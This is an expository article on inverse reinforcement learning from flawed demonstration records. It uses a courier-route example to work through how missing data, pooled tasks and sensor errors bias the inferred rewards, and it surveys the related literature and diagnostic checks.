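# Imperfect demonstration data in reward learning: missing information, data from other tasks, and sensor errors

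## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations and where the record can fail

Reward learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. It expresses the result as a score that a computer can use for planning or prediction. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include learning helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot and predicting taxi routes. The result depends on the record, which may be missing parts, include people doing a different task, or contain sensor errors. The methods still return an answer in each of these cases, and it can look reasonable despite the flawed data.

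A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A courier brings parcels to an office every working day. From the gate, the courier can walk 100 metres along the pavement around a lawn or 70 metres across the grass. The courier's position is the *state*, a step in some direction is an *action*, and the sequence of states and actions on one walk is a *trajectory*. A recorded walk is a *demonstration*, the courier is the *demonstrator*, and the system that studies the walks is the *learner*. A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions by how well they serve the courier's aim, for instance by deducting points for each metre walked and additional points for each metre on grass. The *reward gap*, Δ, is the total reward of the pavement route minus that of the lawn route.

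Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour roughly maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000) derived three early IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Arora and Doshi describe most later algorithms as a loop in which the learner guesses a reward, computes the behaviour that would follow from it, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. To compute the behaviour, the learner also needs to know which states each action leads to. The usual framework is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ for later rewards. In IRL, everything but the reward is normally known.

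### Fitting a reward to choices

People do not pick the best option every time, so the learner needs a model of how choices depend on reward. The most common one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value. For the courier it reads

P(pavement) = e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of pavement and lawn, and β measures how consistently the courier picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Set β to 1 and suppose that 80 walks out of 100 follow the pavement. The best estimate of the gap is then Δ = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39. The two counts are the only evidence here. Anything that alters them on their way into the file alters Δ, and the formula has no term that separates such a change from a change of taste.

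Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this model to every step of a trajectory, with the value of an action covering everything that follows from it. (Arora and Doshi write the same likelihood with β as a divisor. A larger β then means more random choice, although their text has it the other way round.)

Real trajectories have too many possible forms to count like this, so the learner describes them by a few measured properties, or features. One of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithms approximated the reward with a linear function, and *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treated the demonstrator as maximising a weighted sum of known features. The average total of each feature per trajectory is its *feature expectation*. For the courier, these are 94 metres walked and 14 metres of grass. *A Primer on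 Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why matching them is useful. If the reward is linear in the features, a learner with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

Many different patterns of behaviour share the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the least committed of them, meaning the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy. That choice leads to

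P(τ) = e^(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) its feature totals, w the weights and Z(w) a sum over all possible trajectories. The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. If a simulated courier using the current weights crosses 20 metres of grass per walk and the recorded walks average 14, fitting lowers the weight on grass and repeats the comparison until the difference disappears. Recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on these equations.

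Under some conditions, the Boltzmann model for single choices leads to the formula for whole trajectories. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity choice, explains the link. If a traveller makes a Boltzmann choice at every junction, and the value of a junction is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the values of the options there, then the values of the intermediate junctions cancel when the probabilities along a route are multiplied. The route's probability is then exponential in its total reward. This result requires that each move has a certain outcome, that rewards are not discounted and that the traveller always reaches the destination. Where outcomes are uncertain, researchers use a variant called maximum causal entropy.

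Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) · P(R)

If two candidates, Δ = 0 and Δ = 1.39, are equally likely at the start, ten walks, eight of them on the pavement, favour 1.39 by about seven to one. A hundred walks in the same proportion favour it by more than two hundred million to one. Ramachandran and Amir also use the prior, P(R), to include what is known about the task, such as that most states carry almost no reward. The posterior, P(R | data), shows how much uncertainty remains because there are few walks. Unless the likelihood has a term for recording errors, the posterior does not include uncertainty about how well the walks were recorded, and a hundred badly recorded walks make it as narrow as a hundred accurate ones.

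### Why many rewards fit even perfect data

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so any demonstration is optimal under it. Arora and Doshi use this case to show that IRL has no unique answer. The Boltzmann model rules out a zero reward for the courier, since that would predict 50 walks each way, but many other rewards still fit. The file determines only one number, Δ, while the reward has two weights. A courier who does not mind distance and loses 0.020 points per metre of grass fits the data. So does one who loses 0.05 points per metre walked and a further 0.041 per metre of grass. More walks past this lawn would not distinguish the two, but they would behave differently at another building where the pavement takes 200 metres and the grass still 70. There, the first courier would keep to the pavement 80% of the time and the second about 3%.

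Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much stays open with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, three kinds of change to the reward leave the trajectories as they were:

- *Potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In effect the demonstrator gets credit for arriving somewhere and loses it again on leaving.
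- Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its average the same.
- Any change at all to transitions that the demonstrator can never reach.

A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes errs, because the frequency of the errors indicates how much worse the mistaken actions are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this type from finite tables of states to continuous ones. Extra knowledge can also help determine the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the data identify the reward exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state.

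The rewards that fit the demonstrations often all lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, and then any of them will do. Problems can arise when the reward is used in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, and the new environment responds differently to some actions, the learned reward for those actions can be practically anything.

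This ambiguity is separate from the problem of a faulty record, though their effects add up. With perfect data and the right choice model, the true reward is always among the candidates that fit the data. A faulty record removes that guarantee, and more data with the same faults will not restore it. Skalse and colleagues note that their results hold only if the data come from the process the learner assumes, which they think is unlikely to be perfectly true in practice.

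### From the courier's aim to the stored file

Between the courier's aim and the learner's dataset lie the walk itself, a sensor such as a phone or a camera, and whoever assembles the file. Tran and colleagues write the whole chain as one probability:

p(y, τ | c) = p(s₀ | c) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, c) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, c) · p(y | τ, c)

The context c contains everything relevant to the trip, such as the destination and what the traveller knows. The factor π is the choice model, and the reward enters only through it. P describes how the environment responds to each action. The last factor is the *observation model*, the probability of the record y given what actually happened. Standard IRL drops that factor and treats y as if it were τ.

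If reward learning doesn't account for recording errors, those errors distort the inferred reward. Tran and colleagues write that "GPS error is not behavioral randomness" and give the example of a traveller whose recorded route avoids a toll road. The cause could be the price, a school deadline, lack of a vehicle, poor information, congestion or a gap in the GPS trace, and a flexible enough reward function can fit the effects of all six.

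The faults fall into three kinds, according to what is wrong with the file.

| Kind | Form | Where it enters | In the courier's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Missing steps (a *gap*) | At the sensor, or when someone trims the file | Trees hide part of the lawn from the camera |
| Missing information | Missing actions | At the sensor | The file has positions but no steering or effort |
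| Missing information | Missing context | Between what the courier knew and what anyone stored | The courier avoids wet grass, and the file has no weather |
| Data from other tasks | Whole foreign demonstrations | At the aim, then at the pooling of the data | The gardener's walks are in the same file |
| Data from other tasks | A change of task within one demonstration | At the aim, then at the cutting of the data | After the delivery the courier looks for a lunch spot |
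| Sensor error | Random | At the sensor | Each position is a few metres off, in any direction |
| Sensor error | Systematic | At the sensor | Every position lies five metres too far north |

Missing data does the least harm when it is equally likely on every route. In *selective loss*, the chance of losing data depends on what the demonstrator did; the trees, for example, hide only walks across the grass. Missing actions are common when a camera records the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi mention a robot that watches a person pick fruit but cannot see how much force the person uses on ripe and unripe fruit.

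Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) distinguish missing context, or *unrecorded context*, from partial observation in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Unrecorded context is information that the demonstrator saw and acted on but that is missing from the dataset. In partial observation, neither the demonstrator nor the analyst sees some part of the world.

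The gardener's walks are good demonstrations of gardening, but they become a fault when someone pools them with the courier's walks without labels, producing *mixed data*. A single recording can also mix useful and irrelevant behavior. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, point out that recorded data usually contain unnecessary motions, and that someone has to cut out the part worth imitating. Random sensor errors tend to cancel when the learner averages positions over many walks. They may not cancel when it counts how many walks touched the grass, and a constant offset does not cancel in either case.

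### How others draw the lines

Arora and Doshi's survey has formal versions of most of this. Their basic definition of IRL takes an MDP without its reward and a set of demonstrated trajectories, and it includes the sentence "We assume that all τ ∈ D are perfectly observed" (D is the dataset). Two later definitions relax the set-up:

- *IRL with imperfect perception.* The learner has only observed states and actions, Obs(S) and Obs(A). Either some state–action pairs of a trajectory are absent, or some of the observed pairs differ from the real ones. The task is still to find the one reward that best explains the behaviour.
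- *Multi-task IRL.* The demonstrations come from K MDPs without rewards, where K may be unknown. The task is to find K reward functions that together explain the data, which means also working out which trajectory belongs to which reward.

The imperfect-perception definition covers both gaps and sensor errors. It helps to separate them because a gap is usually visible in the file and a wrong reading usually is not. The multi-task definition has the learner recover all K rewards, but the owner of a mixed dataset often wants only one. Unrecorded context fits neither definition well, because every pair is present and correct as far as it goes, and what is missing is a part of the state that nobody listed. The survey also treats demonstrators with unreliable senses as a separate case. For example, if a courier walks around a lawn because they wrongly believe it is flooded, the recorded path is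 accurate but reflects a mistaken belief.

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022), a Stanford doctoral thesis on robot learning, uses nearly the same terms in a different sense. It sorts demonstrations by how far the demonstrator differs from the robot that has to learn. *Suboptimal* demonstrations come from the right robot but show poor behaviour, such as a needlessly long path to an object. *Cross-domain* demonstrations come from a different body or different dynamics but still correspond to something the learner can do, as when one simulated ant has four legs and the other has five. *Infeasible* demonstrations have no such counterpart. For example, an arm with three joints that moves only in one plane cannot follow a seven-joint arm that can reach anywhere around itself.

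Skill, body and dynamics are all properties of the demonstrator, and Cao takes the trajectories as given. A flawless recording can therefore fall into any of Cao's groups, and a recording of an expert with the right body can have every fault in the table. The remedies also differ. Cao weights suboptimal and infeasible demonstrations so that the robot learns more from the better or more achievable ones. A low weight would be a poor remedy for a walk that the courier did well but the GPS placed on the wrong side of the kerb, because it would suppress the useful behaviour along with the error.

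A demonstrator's mistakes are different from errors in the record. If the courier stumbles onto the grass one day in five and the file shows it, the file is accurate, and the model accounts for the stumbling through β. But the two can look alike. Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. The data are also consistent with every doctor choosing correctly. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors more.

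## What a learner infers when it ignores the fault

With only two routes, it is easy to calculate the error a learner makes by ignoring a recording fault. Suppose the true reward gap is 2, with β = 1 as before. The courier then takes the pavement on 88.1% of walks, and a learner with a long, accurate record recovers Δ = ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. A fault changes the recorded share of pavement walks, and a learner that ignores the fault applies the same formula to the changed share.

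| What happens to the record | Pavement share in the file | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| 40% of all walks go missing at random | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| Half of the pavement walks go missing | 78.7% | 1.31 |
| Half of the lawn walks go missing | 93.7% | 2.69 |
| 10% of walks appear under the wrong route | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 20% of walks appear under the wrong route | 72.8% | 0.99 |
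| 20% of walks belong to someone with a gap of −2 | 72.8% | 0.99 |

### Missing, mixed and misread walks

Random loss only reduces the precision of the inferred gap, which still centres on 2. The standard error is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of walks and p the pavement share. It is about 0.10 for 1,000 walks and 0.13 for the 600 left after a random loss of 40%.

Selective loss moves the estimate itself. If a fraction k₁ of the pavement walks and a fraction k₂ of the lawn walks survive, the learner infers

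Δ + ln(k₁/k₂)

Trees that hide half of the lawn walks therefore add ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the gap, and parked vans that hide half of the pavement walks subtract the same amount. Once more than 86.5% of the pavement walks are missing, the file contains more lawn walks than pavement walks, and the learner infers that the courier likes grass. Losing a given fraction of the pavement walks shifts the gap by the same amount for every courier, so a much smaller loss reverses a weak preference. With a true gap of 0.1, losing 10% of the pavement walks is enough.

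For mixed data, suppose the gardener likes the lawn as much as the courier dislikes it. The gardener's gap is then −2, and the gardener takes the pavement on 11.9% of walks. If one walk in five is the gardener's, the pavement share in the file is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728, and the learner infers a gap of 0.99. This matches neither person's gap, nor the average of the two weighted by number of walks, which is 1.2.

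If a camera assigns 10% of the walks on each route to the other route, the errors do not cancel, because the courier takes the pavement much more often. Out of 1,000 walks, about 88 pavement walks are recorded as lawn walks and only 12 lawn walks as pavement walks, so the inferred gap falls to 1.42. The previous section's file, with 80 pavement walks in 100 and a gap of 1.39, could have come from such a camera and a courier whose real gap is 1.95. However much the courier hates grass, at most 90% of recorded walks are on the pavement on average, so the inferred gap levels off at ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

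At a misreading rate of 20%, the pavement share is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119, or about 0.73, the same as for the gardener. Swapping the label on one of the courier's walks changes the count just as replacing that walk with one by someone of the opposite taste would. A file with 728 pavement walks in 1,000 also fits a courier with a real gap of 0.99 and a perfect camera, or a courier with a gap of 2 and 64% of the pavement walks missing. The pooled counts cannot distinguish these cases, so the tests in the next section need more detail from each record.

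The standard error and the fit don't reveal the fault either. With 1,000 walks, the misread file gives an estimate of 1.42 with a standard error of 0.08, slightly smaller than the accurate file's. The true gap is seven standard errors away, and a million walks would only narrow the interval around 1.42. A gap of 1.42 also reproduces the misread file's counts exactly. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a reward can match the demonstrations and still rank unacceptable behaviour above acceptable behaviour.

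### From two routes to many features

Maximum-entropy IRL stops fitting when the expected features match the recorded ones, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still build on this rule. A fault that changes the recorded feature averages by δφ therefore moves the point at which fitting stops. For a small change, the weights shift by roughly

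δw ≈ Σ⁻¹ δφ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across trajectories under the fitted model. The inverse appears because Σ measures how fast the expected features respond to the weights. Where they respond slowly, the weights must move a long way to absorb a small error.

The courier's case can be used to check the formula, with a single feature that equals 1 for a pavement walk and 0 for a lawn walk, so that its weight is Δ. Misreading 10% of walks lowers the feature's average from 0.881 to 0.805, a change of −0.076, and the variance is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −0.73 in Δ, while the exact shift is −0.58. It overshoots because the variance grows as the share of pavement walks moves towards one half, reaching 0.157 at a share of 0.805. For the missing lawn walks, which move the share in the other direction, the formula undershoots,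 predicting +0.53 when the exact shift is +0.69. The formula is a good guide to the direction and rough size of the shift, and becomes accurate as the error shrinks.

The formula also shows why faulty records distort the inferred gap most when the demonstrator is very consistent. At a gap of 2, lowering the pavement share by one percentage point lowers the inferred gap by 0.09. A courier with a gap of 5 takes the pavement on 99.3% of walks, and the same one-point error lowers the inferred gap by 0.92. An error of 0.7 points the other way removes every lawn walk from the file and makes the estimate infinite. The learner infers the strength of a preference mainly from the rare exceptions, which a few wrong records can outnumber. Villin and colleagues' theory does not apply to a demonstrator who never errs.

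The gap equals ln P(pavement) − ln P(lawn), and most of its shift of −0.58 comes from the lawn term, which contributes −0.49. The pavement term contributes −0.09. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound of this form for sequential tasks. The bound splits the reward error into one part from estimating long-run values and another from estimating the logarithms of the action probabilities. The second part is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the states.

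A penalty on extreme rewards limits the magnification. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, with a suitable penalty, the reward error is at most 1/μ times the mismatch in how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state and action, where μ measures how sharply the penalty curves. But this error is the distance from the solution of the penalised problem, so the theorem guarantees stability but not that the answer is close to the courier's real reward.

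An error can also grow when the learner estimates several weights from similar situations. Suppose the courier loses 0.020 points per metre walked and another 0.037 per metre of grass, which gives a gap of 2 at the familiar lawn. A second lawn on the round is 75 metres across and 100 metres around, and the gap there is 2.29. Accurate records from both lawns determine both weights, but the lawns are so similar that the distance weight depends on a small difference between the two gaps. If the camera at the first lawn misreads 10% of walks and the one at the second is perfect, the learner infers a distance weight of 0.108 instead of 0.020 and a grass weight of 0.066 instead of 0.037.

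Both weights still have the right sign, and the learned reward fits both files exactly. Its predictions are wrong, however, at the building from the previous section, where the pavement route is 200 metres long and the grass route is 70. The real courier would take each route half the time, but the learned reward predicts the pavement route less than once in ten thousand trips.

In the formula, Σ has very little variance in one direction, so its inverse is large in that direction. If the variance is zero, as with one lawn and two weights, the data provide no information about that direction. Experiments with longer tasks are consistent with this. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) found that learned behaviour in gridworlds and a car-racing task was highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature totals. These errors arose because the demonstrations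 covered only a small part of the state space.

The formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain outcomes, because feature totals then vary through luck as well as choice, and only the variation due to choice is informative about the weights. Villin and colleagues replace the plain covariance with a matrix that leaves out the variation due to luck. The two matrices are equal when every action has a certain outcome. They also analyse an expert whose behaviour follows a slightly different reward from the true one, for example because the learner assumes the wrong β. Their error bound then includes a part that remains even as more demonstrations shrink the rest. The misread courier's error would also persist with more data, because the file looks the same as an accurate record of a courier with a gap of 1.42.

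### What a faulty record rules out

A learner can identify all the rewards that remain possible instead of a single best estimate. In *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) studied this set of rewards when the learner has only a perturbed or incomplete version of the demonstrator's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Newer work calls such a set the *feasible reward set*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it both for an optimal expert and for one who falls short of optimal by an amount within a known range.

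An incomplete policy leaves the set larger than necessary but still containing the truth, while a perturbed policy can exclude the truth. For a courier who always takes the better route, a pavement walk implies Δ ≥ 0. A junction with no record adds no condition. Misreading a single pavement walk as a lawn walk adds the condition Δ ≤ 0. Only Δ = 0 satisfies both conditions, so the set no longer contains the true gap of 2.

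*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a bound with the same asymmetry, for tasks with several interacting demonstrators. It limits how far each truly feasible reward can lie from the nearest reward in the estimated set:

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ · [the file contains action a in state s, but the expert never takes it] + γ · Σ |V(s′) · (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a))|

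The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and ζ is a constant. V is a value function, and P̂ is the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities P. The bracketed term increases when the learner attributes to the expert an action the expert never takes, but not when it omits one the expert does take. The final term grows with errors in P̂. If the learner estimates P̂ from the same faulty data, the fault can increase both terms.

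That protection against missing data depends on the demonstrator being optimal. The Boltzmann model uses frequencies, so the absence of lawn walks counts as evidence against the lawn, and the selective losses in the table therefore shift the estimate.

A learner can also allow for imperfect behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator an allowance ε, the most reward that the demonstrator's behaviour may give up relative to the best possible. They keep the rewards that respect every allowance at once. The courier gives up 0.119 × 2 ≈ 0.24 points per walk by sometimes crossing the lawn. With that allowance and an accurate file, the gaps from −0.27 to 2 remain possible. (Kim and colleagues also fix the overall scale of the reward, which this example leaves out.)

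With the 10% misreading, the range becomes −0.30 to 1.22, which excludes the true gap. Including it would take an allowance of 0.39, more than the courier's own behaviour requires. Kim and colleagues assume that the allowances never exclude a correct reward, and they list data corruption as one reason demonstrations may be imperfect. ε must therefore be large enough to account for the camera's errors as well as the courier's behaviour.

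Pooling tasks breaks the assumption more severely. A gardener with the same allowance would have a range of −2 to 0.27. Only gaps from −0.27 to 0.27 fit both people, and neither true value is in that range. This happens even if the gardener contributes just a few walks, as long as they reflect the gardener's usual habits, whereas so few walks would hardly affect the pooled count.

Kim and colleagues instead criticize maximum-likelihood fitting because it tends to give high rewards to frequent behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good. They construct datasets on which, with suitable allowances, their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while maximum-entropy IRL and a ranking-based method retain an error of fixed size. These examples do not establish that likelihood methods usually do worse on ordinary data.

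### Which wrong assumptions IRL tolerates

A recording fault and an unexpected habit of the demonstrator can be modelled in the same way. The learner assumes that behaviour follows from the reward by a rule f, the *behavioural model*, but the data actually follow another rule g. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R), where R is the true reward. In the courier example, f is the Boltzmann formula, and g is the same formula followed by the camera's errors.

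Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which differences between f and g do no harm, using two standards of success. The looser one requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The Boltzmann model meets it if every action has a positive probability of appearing in the data and the best action in each state remains the most frequent. All the faults in the table meet this standard because the pavement remains the more common route. A planner that picks the best route would choose correctly whether the gap is 0.99 or 2.69. The faults would no longer meet the standard if selective loss exceeded 86.5% or misreading exceeded 50%.

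The stricter standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. Under this standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which scales every gap by the same factor and so leaves the ranking intact. Misreading shrinks large gaps more than small ones. At a misreading rate of 10%, true gaps of 1, 2 and 5 become 0.78, 1.42 and 2.14. A planner that must accept either one bad choice with a gap of 5 or two bad choices with a gap of 2 each should accept the two, because their gaps total only 4. Under the learned reward, the totals are 2.14 for the one and 2.83 for the two, so the planner wrongly accepts the single larger mistake.

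The other common models are no more robust. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no difference between the assumed demonstrator and the real one. Under the stricter standard, maximum causal entropy tolerates a wrong weight on its randomness term but no other error. The simple "most frequent action" test also doesn't work for this model, because a demonstrator of this type may often take an inferior action.

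These are yes-or-no results, so a slightly wrong ranking counts as a failure. To measure the size of the failure, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards that is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. A small change in the recorded policy is guaranteed to produce a small change in the inferred reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. No continuous behavioural model has this property, and that includes the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models.

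A courier who barely cares which route to take shows why. Reward gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 between the two routes produce similar pavement shares, 52.5% and 47.5%, but the two rewards rank the routes in opposite order, so the distance between the rewards is 1. Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large without changing the courier's choices, even when the part that affects those choices is tiny.

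The theorem is a worst-case result, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove it. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible courier, but a particular courier can still be safe, as the arithmetic above shows for a gap of 2 and a 1% misreading rate.

Errors in the learner's model of the environment can be worse. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that nearly correct transition probabilities and a nearly correct discount factor do not guarantee nearly correct rankings, however small the error, though they had presumed otherwise in 2022. Their example is a grid where a move to the right goes straight on firm ground, but on slippery ground is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward might give 1 for each of the three outcomes, and another −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on slippery ground and so lead to the same behaviour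 there, but on firm ground the first encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

Position errors can create this confusion, because firm ground looks slippery when the learner estimates the transitions from jittery GPS tracks. The grid example, however, depends on rewards that differ by outcome. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards under consideration might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still included. A learner that considers only distance and surface may be safer for that reason.

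### How large the error usually is

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful analysis in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they start with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any dataset, they construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the learner's model in every state but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. They do this by raising the demonstrator's probability of choosing actions within an extremely narrow band around each action in the dataset. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

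Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a minimum rate c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error of the inferred parameters θ̂ then satisfies

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed policy predicts the real policy's actions. It is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, at the true parameters θ*. A better model of the demonstrator's behaviour therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the reward error.

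In the courier's case, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the gaps that the learner considers possible, which is the same variance that appeared in the weight-shift formula. For gaps between −2 and 2, c is 0.105. The divergence caused by 10% misreading is 0.024, so the squared error can be at most 0.45, and the actual value is 0.34. If the learner also considers gaps up to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit on the error itself rises from 0.67 to 2.7, which is too loose to be of use. (Hong and colleagues require the curvature of the real policy too, and the misread file does not have it everywhere. With a single choice and plentiful data, the curvature of the learner's model is enough.)

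They tested the relationship in simulation and with people. In three small gridworlds, the demonstrator either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards, and the learner assumed neither bias. The reward error grew gradually as the learner's model diverged from the demonstrator's behavior. In the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred position fell as the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards this human policy. All of these tests used biased demonstrators and accurate records, so they support the general relationship between model error and reward error but don't measure the effect of sensor errors.

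Skalse and Abate raise three objections to Hong and colleagues' analysis. It assumes that a single reward fits best, which is seldom true of real tasks, and it leaves open how often the curvature condition holds. It also measures error as the distance between parameters, which may have little to do with behaviour. The courier example illustrates this last objection. When misreading turns a gap of 5 into 2.14, the parameter error is 2.86, but the learner still ranks the two routes correctly. When the loss of 15% of the pavement walks turns a gap of 0.1 into −0.06, the parameter error is only 0.16, but the learner ranks the routes wrongly. The second error is therefore more serious for choosing the better route, although the first is more serious for weighing the lawn against other considerations.

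Earlier experiments suggest that modelling the right kind of error matters more than getting its size exactly right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming Boltzmann choice for a demonstrator with a different bias harmed inference badly. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong parameter did much better. This holds only partly for the misread courier. A learner that assumes a 5% misreading rate infers a gap of 1.65, which is closer to the truth than the 1.42 it infers when it ignores misreading. If it assumes 15%, it infers 2.67, which is further from the truth than 1.42.

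The courier's counts do not determine the correct rate, because they give one number for two unknowns. More data does not necessarily solve this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe 2018 theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning a reward and a behavioural model together from one stream of behaviour. If the learner favours the simplest combination of the two, there are always some solutions that fit the data but get the reward badly wrong.

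## Finding out which fault a dataset has

When several faults explain the pooled counts equally well, six checks can narrow down the cause. The early checks take little effort and provide the groupings by device, person and day that the later ones need.

### Where the fields came from and where the gaps fall

The first step is to trace every field to the device, clock and person that produced it, which shows where an error could have entered but not whether one did. For the courier's file, this means listing which camera covered which lawn, when anyone moved or replaced a camera, who labelled the walks and what they threw away. If the pavement share drops on the day a new camera arrives, the camera is the first thing to check, although the courier's habits may have changed with the season. Running the old and new cameras side by side for a few days would help to distinguish the two explanations.

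The record of who gave each demonstration also needs checking. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, but in a few cases two drivers who shared a taxi also shared a GPS logger. Treating each logger as one driver would merge those two drivers' preferences.

Some fields come from software rather than a sensor. *The path inference filter* (Hunter, Abbeel and Bayen, 2011) uses GPS readings from San Francisco taxis, taken between 10 seconds and two minutes apart. At 50 km/h, a taxi covers 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so a program has to infer the route between readings. *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness* (Newson and Krumm, 2009) does this by scoring each candidate road on its distance from the reading, and each candidate route on how closely its length matches the straight line between readings. The second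 score favours direct routes, so when readings are sparse, the inferred routes may be more direct than the ones actually driven. The effect was small on Newson and Krumm's own test drive, where the wrongly added and missing stretches came to 0.11% of the route's length with 30 seconds between readings.

The second check is to plot the gaps against place, time and the actions just before and after them. Gaps clustered beside the trees suggest selective loss, while an even spread suggests random loss. But the plot includes only gaps that are visible in the file. If the camera starts recording only when it detects someone, a walk across the lawn that is hidden from the camera leaves no gap.

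A second sensor can test for selective loss. Suppose the courier carries a phone on 200 walks, and it records 176 on the pavement and 24 on the lawn. The camera recorded 172 of the pavement walks (98%) and 12 of the lawn walks (50%). By the formula for selective loss, the camera's file overstates the reward gap by ln(0.98/0.50) ≈ 0.67. With only 24 lawn walks, the true share that the camera records could be from about 30% to 70%, which puts the overstatement between 0.3 and 1.2. A fully recorded subset, such as the weeks after someone trimmed the trees, would also work if the courier's habits stayed the same.

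The second sensor needs to work where the first one fails. Newson and Krumm saw particularly high GPS noise in tunnels and between tall buildings. Two GPS receivers in one car would both be unreliable in a tunnel, so agreement between them there wouldn't show that either was accurate.

### Different actions from the same state

The third check is to look for matching recorded states that led to different actions, such as two walks that start at the same gate at the same hour and take different routes. Such pairs do not prove that context is missing, because a Boltzmann demonstrator can take different actions in the same state anyway. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), which uses driving data from a large Brazilian city, instead assumes that drivers always choose the best route and only look random because an outside observer cannot see all of their rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL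 is a special case of this model, so a good fit does not show whether the driver was inconsistent or the analyst lacked information.

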